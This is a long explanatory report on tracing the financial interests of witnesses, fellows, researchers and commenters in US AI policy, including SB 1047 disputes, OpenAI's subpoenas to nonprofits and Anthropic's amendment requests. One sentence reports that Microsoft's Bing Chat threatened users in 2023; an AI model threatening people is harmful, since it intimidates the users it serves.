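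Leach quotes representative passages but doesn't count how often each framing appeared or who used it first. A stronger test would compare senators' speeches before and after a hearing, and compare senators who attended with similar colleagues who did not. If senators repeated an unusual phrase or a factual error that first appeared in one witness's testimony, that would be better evidence of the witness's influence than if they repeated a familiar metaphor.

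Even a borrowed idea may have little effect on legislation. Blumenthal said in 2023 that he did not expect a pause in AI development, which Leach interprets as a sign that he had accepted the technology as inevitable. Blumenthal has since co-sponsored a bill with Hawley that would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control.

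## Checking a witness's financial interests

A witness list gives each person's employer, but usually not who funds that employer or which companies the witness partly owns. The US House's Truth in Testimony form is a good place to start, but it mainly covers government money, while much of the money in disputes over AI legislation comes from companies and philanthropies.

### What the House form asks

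Clause 2(g)(5) of House Rule XI requires witnesses who appear in a non-governmental capacity, such as company executives or professors, to attach a CV to their written statement and disclose any relevant government money and outside roles. Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) explains the clause.

The witness must list federal grants and contracts from the past 36 months, with the amount and source of each, and any contracts, grants or payments from foreign governments in the same period, with the amount and country. Both lists cover money that went to the witness or to an entity the witness represents, but only if it relates to the subject of the hearing. For example, an executive who testifies for a developer about military AI would have to list the company's Pentagon contracts for AI, but not a contract to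 supply office software.

The witness must also say whether they are a fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in the subject. A fiduciary normally has a legal duty to act for another person or body, but the rule's examples are broader, covering advisers as well as directors and officers. The rule doesn't require the witness to disclose what the role pays.

Committees must publish these disclosures online at least 24 hours before the testimony if practicable, and otherwise no later than a day after it. They appear beside the written statements in the House's committee repository, but some are hard to find. The Investigative Reporting Workshop, a journalism centre that built a database of testimony from 2011 to 2018, found forms that were mislabelled, filed under the wrong witness or updated long after the hearing.

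A committee can ask witnesses for more than the House rule requires. The Natural Resources Committee asks about litigation involving the federal government, and the Foreign Affairs Committee asks about foreign government money that a witness is still negotiating. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2021) also asks on a form whether the witness is registered as a foreign agent.

The House has few ways to punish an incomplete disclosure form. A missing disclosure can delay a bill only if a member of the committee objected in time and the committee mishandled the objection. A resolution proposed in 2021 would have barred witnesses who wilfully failed to disclose, and would have replaced the question about fiduciary roles with a narrower one about entities paid by certain foreign sources. The House never adopted it, according to the legislative database Legilist.

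Lying on the form is more serious. On a form used before the latest major rule change, the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) warned witnesses that concealing material information from a committee is a crime. According to the foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft, federal prosecutors have also cited a witness's forms in an indictment for acting as an unregistered foreign agent, though an indictment is only an allegation.

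### What the form leaves out

A witness can complete the form fully and honestly without naming any private donors. The House-wide rule doesn't require witnesses to disclose which companies or foundations fund their employer, whether they own shares in an AI company, or what consulting fees they receive. An advisory role might still appear under the question about fiduciaries.

Witnesses can also avoid disclosing their employer's government money by saying that they speak only for themselves. Each witness chooses between "self" and "organization" on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*. The New Republic's *Think Tankers Are Skirting Congress’s New Conflict of Interest Rules* (2021) found that many think-tank witnesses chose "self", even after House Democrats strengthened the disclosure rule that January.

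One was Anne-Marie Slaughter, the chief executive of the think tank New America, who testified about American diplomacy in February 2021. New America reported on its website more than $4 million in funding from the State Department, but her form omitted it. After the magazine asked, New America contacted the committee to update the form and called the omission an oversight. As chief executive, Slaughter was an officer, so the fiduciary question arguably covered her role. An ordinary research fellow who chooses "self" may not have to mention the think tank's money.

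The requirement that money be "related" to the hearing leaves room for judgement too. POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* examined 21 appearances before the Foreign Affairs Committee by experts from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) between 2016 and 2018. Fourteen reported no relevant foreign government funding, six reported some, and one form was missing. An outsider could check those answers because CSIS publishes its donors, but Responsible Statecraft (2021) found that the other three think tanks the committee invited most often published incomplete funding information or none.

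The Senate has no chamber-wide version of the House form. Its rules generally require witnesses to submit a written statement a day before the hearing, but not a list of grants or outside roles. Committees can ask for more, so an investigator should check the committee's rules. California's legislature does not appear to have a general disclosure rule for witnesses either. The state's lobbying reports are not designed to show whether a scientist who testifies on a bill owns shares in a company the bill would affect.

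### Where to look next

Other records can fill some of the gaps:

| Interest | Does the House-wide rule require it? | Other places to check |
|---|---|---|
| Federal or foreign government money | Yes, if related to the hearing and received in the past 36 months | Federal spending records; the employer's accounts |
| Directorships and advisory roles | Yes, if the organisation has an interest in the subject | Company websites; nonprofit tax returns |
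| Private donors to the employer | No | The employer's donor list; funders' tax returns and grant databases |
| Shares and options | No | Securities filings; company statements; reports of funding rounds |
| Consulting fees | No | The witness's CV; disclosures in published papers |
| Work as a lobbyist | No | Federal and state lobbying registers |

If a witness works for a think tank that is a charity, its public tax return names its directors and best-paid staff but normally not its donors. Private foundations have to list the grants they make, so searching for the think tank in the returns of likely funders is often a better way to find out who funds it.

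Shares in private companies are harder to trace. A start-up that raises money usually files a short notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the notice names only its executives and directors, not its investors. Press reports of funding rounds may be the only public source for the investors' names, and a founder's exact stake usually stays private. The investigator can also ask the witness, whose answer may correct a mistake in the public record.

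Finally, an investigator should check what the witness said before acquiring the interest. If the witness held the same view years earlier, the money probably didn't create it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who supported the moratorium on state AI laws, for example, made three House appearances in 2025. An investigator should compare his disclosure forms for them, starting with whether he represented himself or R Street. If he represented R Street, the form should list its related federal and foreign government money. Either way, the form would not show whether AI companies fund R Street, so a blank disclosure isn't evidence that they don't. An investigator can look for R Street's funders in its own donor information and in foundations' tax returns.

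Thierer's 2025 opposition to state AI rules fits his earlier work. In 2014, while at the Mercatus Center, another free-market research group, he published *Permissionless Innovation*, a book that argues against making innovators seek approval before they try new technologies. If a technology company does fund R Street, it may be paying to spread views Thierer already held rather than buying his opinion. That funding could still affect Congress by giving one side more experts with time to testify.

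### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The 2024 dispute over California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, produced accusations of hidden interests on both sides. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm was one of the bill's three co-sponsors (in California, outside groups that help develop and promote a bill). He had also co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security company.

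Hendrycks testified for the bill on July 2, 2024. Gray Swan launched publicly two weeks later. That week, Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site, argued that he could profit because the bill required outside audits of large models and Gray Swan's tools might supply the data for those audits.

Hendrycks replied that the bill called for auditors to check whether a company had done what it said, much as an accounting firm would, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that the auditors would still need test data, which developers could collect with a tool like Gray Swan's. This is a reasonable point, since a company can gain from an audit rule without doing audits. But developers could have used their own tests or a competitor's tools, so it was very uncertain how much Gray Swan would have gained.

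The article also claimed that the lobbying arm wrote the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the lobbying arm, had said on a podcast in May that it gave technical advice, while Senator Scott Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Settling the question would require the drafts. The site later corrected its description of the bill, which had wrongly said that a new state agency would designate the auditors.

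On July 25, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it had no position on SB 1047 and would not design products to meet the bill's audit requirements. Fortune (2024) reported that Hendrycks announced the same decision on X. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, valued the stake at about $20 million, but this is hard to check because the company was private and had only just launched.

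The public therefore learned of the stake after his testimony, and he gave it up about three weeks after testifying. Gray Swan had been working without publicity until its launch, so legislators at the July 2 hearing would have had trouble discovering his role unless he mentioned it. A House-style form would have covered his role as the company's chief strategy adviser, but only if he judged that Gray Swan had an interest in the subject. It would not have covered his equity, which could have made him rich, and it would still have covered his advisory role after he gave up the equity.

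Critics could also have raised Hendrycks's connection to Elon Musk, who later backed the bill. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts to rein* (2024) reported in June that Hendrycks was a safety adviser to Musk's xAI. Hendrycks told Time that he held no xAI equity and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest.

His organisation remained a sponsor of SB 1047 after he gave up his Gray Swan shares, which is good evidence that money was not his main reason for supporting the bill. He may still have had other reasons, such as the influence his organisation would gain if the bill became law. Giving up the shares also doesn't show whether the bill was wise.

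### Fei-Fei Li and World Labs

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed the bill while running her AI start-up, World Labs. Goldman (2024), citing Reuters, wrote in Fortune in May that the start-up's investors included Andreessen Horowitz. In July, SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li reportedly raises $100M for new spatial intelligence startup* (2024) cited a Financial Times report that World Labs had raised about $100 million and was worth more than $1 billion.

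Andreessen Horowitz was one of the bill's most prominent opponents. In a letter to Wiener that summer, the firm said that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and investment. On August 6, Fortune published an op-ed in which Li (2024) argued that the bill would hurt open-source developers, universities and "little tech". Neither the op-ed nor its author bio mentioned World Labs or its investors.

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who supported the bill, criticized this omission in The Guardian, where he also accused Li of repeating Andreessen Horowitz's misleading arguments. The omission is real, but Li's investors were not a secret, since Fortune had named them three months earlier. Readers of the op-ed would have had to know that or look it up, which Fortune's editors could have prevented by adding one sentence.

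The dispute resurfaced in September, when Newsom vetoed the bill and asked Li to help lead a group that would propose new safeguards. The Office of the Governor of California (2024) quoted Li, identifying her as co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Fortune (2024), reporting on the veto, said that World Labs had by then raised $230 million and that Li had opposed the bill.

*Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024) reports that the bill's supporters complained about Li's appointment and pointed to her start-up, World Labs. Li replied that safeguards should involve the people who are building AI. If start-up founders and academics had a conflict of interest, she said, so did the leaders of large technology companies, who had "the biggest seat at the table". This is a good argument for including her in the group, but it doesn't explain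 why readers of the op-ed should not have known about World Labs.

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, about as much as World Labs had reportedly raised in total by July. The company was therefore unlikely to train a covered model soon, though it might have done so later or used open models that the bill would have affected. Andreessen Horowitz, a major investor in World Labs, had a much larger interest because it owned parts of many AI companies. Li had an obvious reason to stay on good terms with the firm, but there is no public evidence that it asked her to write the op-ed or that she would otherwise have supported the bill.

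If Li had testified in the House, the form would have covered her position at World Labs but not who had invested in the company, which was the most controversial fact in her case.

Both Hendrycks and Li had a financial interest that a reasonable listener would want to know about. Hendrycks gave his up and Li kept hers, so money is a weaker explanation for his view of the bill than for hers. But founders usually start companies in fields they already care about, so each might have held the same view without owning any shares.

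### Would wider disclosure help?

The obvious reform is to ask witnesses about private funding and shares as well as government money. Its value depends on how lawmakers use the answers, and experiments suggest that people often adjust too little for a disclosed conflict of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had participants guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the participant guessed high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not have to, perhaps because they felt that the warning made exaggeration more acceptable. Participants who were told of the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough, and earned less than those who were not told.

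*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that disclosure can even increase the pressure to follow advice. People trusted the adviser less but worried that refusing the advice would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure or when people could decide in private.

These results probably apply only partly to a legislature, because senators rarely mind offending a witness and have staff and political opponents who will point out a conflict. The results still suggest that committee staff should list a witness's interests in the briefing papers, where members can consider them before the hearing, instead of relying on the witness to mention them aloud.

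Disclosure may do more to change the behaviour of the people who have to disclose. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so when they knew they would have to disclose it. Hendrycks's decision to give up his shares fits this pattern, although press criticism prompted it and no rule required it.

Audiences may also discount good evidence. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and the doctors had less confidence in trials funded by drug companies even when the design was rigorous. Legislators could make the same mistake by dismissing Li because of her investors, or Hendrycks because of Gray Swan.

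They can often avoid it by checking the claim directly. Li wrote that SB 1047 would "cripple" academic research, but she acknowledged that academic models fell below its threshold. Her argument therefore depended mostly on whether companies would stop releasing the open models that universities use, and whether universities might one day train much larger models. The AI researcher Gary Marcus took this approach in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*. He compared her claims one at a time with his reading of the bill, beginning with her claim about developers' liability for misuse, and did not need to know who had invested in World Labs.

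Knowing a witness's financial interests matters more when nobody can check the witness's claim. If an expert predicts that a bill will drive start-ups out of California in five years, lawmakers must decide how much to trust the expert's judgement, and the expert's large shareholding is relevant to that decision.

Wider disclosure would also burden small nonprofits. A developer's lawyers could complete a longer form in an afternoon, but a small nonprofit might have to search three years of donations for a single hearing, often with only a few days' notice. Some donors would stop giving if their names became public. A rule could avoid most of these problems by covering only shares in affected companies and payments above a fairly high threshold, perhaps $10,000, from companies or funders with a clear interest in the bill. Under such a rule, Hendrycks would have had to disclose his stake in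 Gray Swan before he testified, while a charity funded by small donations would have had nothing to report.

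## Finding who pays for policy expertise

A company or philanthropy may have paid for a witness's expertise years before the hearing, through a research grant, a think-tank salary or a fellowship in a senator's office. These payments are usually legal and often public, but their effect is hard to see.

### Fellows in Congress

A congressional office can get technical help by taking on a fellow, who works for a member or committee while an outside group pays the salary. Because fellows work inside the office, one may brief a senator before a meeting that a lobbyist had to request.

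The best-known dispute is over the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains fellows and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Congress, federal departments and think tanks. Its first funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grant-maker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Open Philanthropy had earlier advertised a similar fellowship, with fully funded placements starting in 2022. Moskovitz has publicly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement consider advanced AI a grave danger.

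Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million to start, and Good Ventures, another nonprofit run by the couple, gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The same donors fund both, so an investigator should check that the figures don't overlap before adding them. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave millions more through donor-advised funds, which are accounts whose owners recommend grants. Such grants appear under the foundation's name, usually without the account owner's.

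In 2023, Horizon fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Others worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Defense Department. Critics objected that a donor with strong views on AI risk was paying people who could help write the rules, though the fellows' influence is not well documented.

Senator Richard Blumenthal's office illustrates the difficulty. His Horizon fellow had worked at OpenAI immediately before joining it, and in 2023 Blumenthal announced a plan to license AI developers. A critic could attribute the idea to Open Philanthropy or to OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy backed early on, so the two are not entirely separate. But Altman had already proposed licences to Blumenthal's subcommittee that May. To credit the fellow, an investigator would need the fellow's start date and an early memo or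 draft containing something Altman had not suggested.

Horizon has also placed fellows at think tanks, including the RAND Corporation and the Brookings Institution. The concern is that a reader may trust a report because RAND published it, without knowing that Open Philanthropy paid the salary of someone who worked on it. An investigator can compare the authors' biographies with Horizon's list of fellows, look for a funding note in the report, and compare its conclusions with those of RAND researchers who had other funders.

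Horizon's supporters reply that Congress badly needs the help. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* explains that Horizon set out to prepare government for new technology after policymakers had struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which argues for donating to Horizon, claims that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. Supporters count this as a success, but a critic could cite it as evidence that the funder's influence lasts.

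Knowing how Horizon selects people would be more useful. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* invites applications from engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors, and does not require policy experience. If Horizon still favours people who already share its funders' views on AI risk, that should be evident in the fellows' earlier writing, which anyone could check.

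Companies pay for fellows too. The American Association for the Advancement of Science runs a "rapid response cohort" of congressional AI fellows, with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. If funding is a reason to distrust the Horizon fellows, it is also a reason to distrust these fellows. In both programmes, a nonprofit stands between the funder and the fellow. How much this limits the funder's influence depends on whether the funder helps choose or place fellows, and on whether a fellow hopes to work for the funder afterwards.

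### Company money in universities

Companies support academic research through grants, awards, conference sponsorship and computing credits, which let researchers use a company's machines or models without paying. Credits can be worth as much as cash to a laboratory that could not otherwise afford to study large models. They are also easier to miss, because they may appear only in a paper's acknowledgements.

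*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that such ties bias the evidence available to lawmakers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, in 2023. The paper also cites research by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, who found that a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one. By that measure, an old summer job would count as much as a current grant.

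Casper and colleagues' most specific example is a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that evidence of risk should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. They found that five of its seventeen authors had company roles that the article did not disclose. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta. Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded AI or data companies, including World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks.

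In October 2024, the article's authors added a note acknowledging that several of them had unlisted affiliations and stating that the article gave only their personal views. The note indicated that conflicts of interest might exist, but not who had them or with which companies. Twenty researchers, including all five authors, published a related article in *Science* in 2025, and its declaration of interests may provide more detail.

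The omission is a fault, because a policymaker might have read the article differently after learning that one of its authors helped run AI research at Meta. But the omission doesn't show that the company roles produced the argument. Twelve other people signed the article, and it also called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, though Casper and colleagues note that it gave regulators no particular role in these.

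Casper and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on anyone's funding. Companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems and can choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Waiting for better evidence before regulating can therefore reward the companies that withhold it. Casper and colleagues propose that governments begin with rules that make developers produce and share evidence.

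### What public commenters cite

Federal agencies also gather expertise by requesting written comments, which most of them publish. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses these comments to study who supplies agencies with evidence about AI.

The researchers found 40 AI dockets, the files for proposed rules and requests for information, at 10 agencies. Each had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with near-identical comments from mass campaigns and unusable files, which left 2,664.

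The researchers used a language model to extract the citations from each comment, and tested it on comments they had marked by hand. It scored between 0.81 and 0.86 out of 1 for finding citations, so the counts contain some errors. Longer comments tend to have more citations, so the researchers used a regression to compare comments of equal length. The regression also allowed for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented several times.

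A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The other groups compare as follows:

| Type of commenter | Citations at equal length (business = 1) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 |
| Civil-society organisations | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 |

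A civil-society or university comment of that length would therefore have nine or ten citations. The differences among the top four groups are not statistically significant.

The groups also cited different kinds of sources. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses cited mostly websites, which aren't necessarily weak evidence, because that category includes company technical reports as well as news and blog posts. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, and Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them. An investigator who reads only a company's own comment could miss a better-documented one from its trade group.

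The researchers found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how much they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. About 56 percent of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. Those 38 consisted of 13 civil-society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade groups.

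The researchers' own figures contradict their statement that businesses most often refer to their own research. Among the research articles businesses cited whose authors could be identified, 16 percent were businesses' own work and 40 percent came from universities. When businesses did cite their own research, 64 percent of it was preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), compared with 39 percent for universities. Preprints made up 42 percent of all cited research, and that share did not differ significantly by type of commenter.

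These results count against what legal scholars call information capture, in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match or check. If companies were doing this through public comments, we would expect their comments to cite many research and legal sources, but they had fewer citations than comments of equal length from any other kind of organisation.

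But comparing comments of equal length leaves out one advantage of money. A company that can afford to write 60 pages may still supply more citations than a university that writes five, and businesses submitted 709 of the comments, more than any other group. A company can also base technical claims on its own unpublished data without citing anything, and the study would not count those claims.

Tran and colleagues did not measure whether agencies acted on the comments, and the earlier research they review is mixed. Susan Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love studied 854 rules and found that when agencies referred to comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. The Tran study also doesn't cover lobbying, job offers or private meetings, and it concerns federal agencies rather than Congress or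 the states. A company could therefore do worse than others on citations and still get the clause it wanted.

The researchers also call civil-society commenters "honest brokers" who broaden a regulator's options, because these commenters cite every kind of source. The data can't support this claim. An advocate can cite court cases, government reports and research papers that all favour one side, and the researchers did not record which policies each comment supported.

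### When companies fund the nonprofits

Tran and colleagues sorted commenters by type of organisation, not by funder, so a nonprofit that relied on company money would still count as civil society. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and colleagues (2021) studied corporate donations to nonprofits and federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016. A nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as a company shortly after receiving money from the company's foundation. Recent grantees' comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. The regulator's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comments when grantees had commented.

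Companies may give to nonprofits that already agree with them, but the timing suggests that the money at least affected which nonprofits spoke up and when. A regulator who didn't know about the grant would have counted the company and the nonprofit as two independent voices. The study covers many industries and ends in 2016, so it shows that this can happen in AI policy but not that it has happened.

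An investigator could apply the same method to OpenAI's foundation. In December 2025, the foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 nonprofits, an average of about $195,000 each, for work such as job training and mental health support for veterans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). This work has no obvious connection to AI safety legislation. But the foundation holds about $130 billion in equity, so later grants could be far larger. It also shares all but one of its board members with the company, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. The investigator could record which recipients later comment on AI rules and compare them with similar nonprofits that received nothing.

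### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, OpenAI tried to find out who was paying for its critics' expertise. Elon Musk was suing the company over its move away from its original nonprofit structure, and OpenAI used the case to subpoena nonprofits that had criticised it. NBC News counted at least seven, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*.

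One was Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and was working to pass SB 53, an AI safety bill then before California's legislature. In August, a sheriff's deputy served a separate subpoena on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at his home. Calvin had earlier worked on SB 1047 for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety.

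OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with people who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI" (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). He said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that subpoenas are routine in litigation. Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, accused the groups of evading the question of "who is really funding them" (The Decoder, *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*).

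Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said he would gladly have told OpenAI that he had no money from Musk. But the company wanted every funding source, with dates and amounts, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Johnston said it had also in effect asked for a list of every journalist and congressional office his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

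The subpoena's text helps settle part of this dispute. Kwon published the nine requests to Encode, and *OpenAI #15*, a hostile commentary by thezvi, reproduces them. Four concerned Musk's role in founding, funding or coordinating with Encode. These fit OpenAI's explanation, because Musk owned a competitor and Encode had taken his side on some points in court. Another covered all of Encode's funders, whether or not they had any link to Musk. The seventh was for all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI.

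Kwon replied that "all" is standard legal language that lawyers then negotiate to narrow, and that the rest of the text made clear OpenAI was interested in Musk. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards. The subpoena to The Midas Project did not mention the bill. But the request about SB 53 covered much more than Musk, and OpenAI could have learned about any coordination with him from the narrower requests. Advocates who expect a company to demand their private messages with legislators may well write fewer of them.

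Some people at OpenAI were uncomfortable too. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and urged the company to engage with its critics more constructively.

OpenAI seems to have learned little. Encode formally objected and refused to hand over any documents. Kwon said Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. He also said that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered and that the period for gathering evidence had closed. OpenAI has published no proof that Musk funded Encode or the Midas Project.

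The subpoenas did not stop SB 53 either, which Governor Newsom signed at the end of September 2025, but they still harmed the nonprofits. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life. He kept quiet about the request for his messages until the bill was law so that the dispute would not distract from it. Johnston said that insurance brokers later refused to cover the Midas Project because of news reports about the case.

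The courts left the main question open. In August 2025, a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI, for the time being, from seeking more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy it and Meta's possible role (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). That decision concerned the offer, so it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI could demand a nonprofit's donor list. In May 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). The verdict did not address who had paid OpenAI's critics.

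## Comparing company requests with state AI safety bills

Investigators rarely see private messages like the ones OpenAI demanded from Encode about SB 53, but they can learn a lot from public documents by comparing the changes a company requested with the changes legislators then made. This works especially well for California's vetoed SB 1047, because several companies' letters requesting changes or objecting to the bill are now public.

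### Matching a request to a clause

An investigator should first collect every dated version of the bill. For SB 1047, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between June 5 and August 22, 2024, followed by the enrolled text, the final version sent to the governor.

The next step is to collect dated letters and testimony. Letters usually contain more detail because witnesses get little time to speak. At a California hearing in July 2024, each side could call two main witnesses, who had about two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024).

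The investigator then splits each letter into separate requests, finds the clause each one concerns, and compares that clause before and after the letter. Each request can be marked as granted, partly granted or refused. These marks should be based on the bill's wording, since sponsors and companies both have reasons to describe a compromise in flattering terms.

An investigator who starts only from company requests will miss changes that no company wanted, so it also helps to list every change to the bill and look for someone who asked for it.

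### Changes that did not come from companies

Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training a model, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. Until August 2024, the bill would also have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. An earlier text of the bill, published by the California Legislature, allowed the division to charge fees.

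Some early amendments had nothing to do with lobbying. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the definition of a covered model still included the words "in 2024" by mistake, and Wiener agreed to remove them. Someone comparing only the two versions of the bill might have attributed that change to a company that disliked the definition.

In a June analysis, the California Assembly's privacy committee proposed a more important amendment, one that would let the Frontier Model Division change the computing threshold starting in 2027. The committee explained that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, while models trained with a tenth as many might one day be dangerous.

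The committee also worried about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the main computing threshold. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining, since OpenAI had said its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples.

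In August, Andreessen Horowitz complained that the power to change the thresholds gave the division "far too much unchecked discretion". The clause granting that power had come from a legislative committee in June.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee the most detailed set of public requests. It did not support the bill as written but promised to if legislators made all its proposed changes. It mainly argued that nobody yet knew how best to prevent an AI catastrophe, so the state should let companies write their own safety plans and hold them liable if a poor plan contributed to a disaster.

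Wiener announced a large package of amendments on August 15. The table compares Anthropic's fifteen requests with the enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Anthropic's request | Final bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm occurs, enforce only against missing or ignored safety plans, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines on developers for safety violations only after harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could seek court orders more broadly | Partly granted |
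| Make the quality of a company's plan a factor in judging whether it took reasonable care | Added | Granted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let an existing agency raise the thresholds | Division abolished, but the agency could move the computing threshold either way and write binding rules for auditors | Partly granted |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Removed | Granted |
| Remove the duty on computing providers to identify large customers | Kept | Refused |
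| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the plan | Also protected reports of unreasonable risk when no law had been broken | Refused |
| Expect less precise and reproducible testing procedures | Specific tests recorded before release, not before training, but in enough detail for others to repeat them | Partly granted |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model that has not yet been tested | Exempted use for "reasonable evaluation" | Unclear |
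| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Perjury clause removed | Granted |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations, and drop a vague catch-all from the list of harms | No such exclusion, and the catch-all kept | Refused |
| Publish a redacted plan instead of filing it with the division | Redacted plan published and sent to the attorney general, who could ask for the full version | Partly granted |
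| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Contractors still covered, but able to rely on the developer's reporting process | Partly granted |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only if the work cost $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, plus a computing threshold | Partly granted |
| Replace deletion of a model as a remedy with secure storage | Deletion no longer named, but secure storage not added | Partly granted |
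| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident | 72 hours kept | Refused |

By this count, legislators granted three requests, partly granted seven and refused four, with one unclear. This fits Anthropic's assessment. In an August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) called the new bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said its benefits now likely outweighed its costs, although the company was not certain.

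A count like this gives the abolition of an agency the same weight as a reporting deadline. "Partly granted" also covers very different outcomes. Suppose a company spent $20 million fine-tuning a model that had cost $300 million to train. Anthropic's formula would have set the threshold at $30 million and exempted the company. The final bill would have covered the company if it had also used enough computing power.

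Legislators restricted fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic had proposed letting the state act against a developer that failed to publish a safety plan or lied about one, even if nobody was hurt. The final bill let the attorney general seek a court order in such a case, but generally not a fine.

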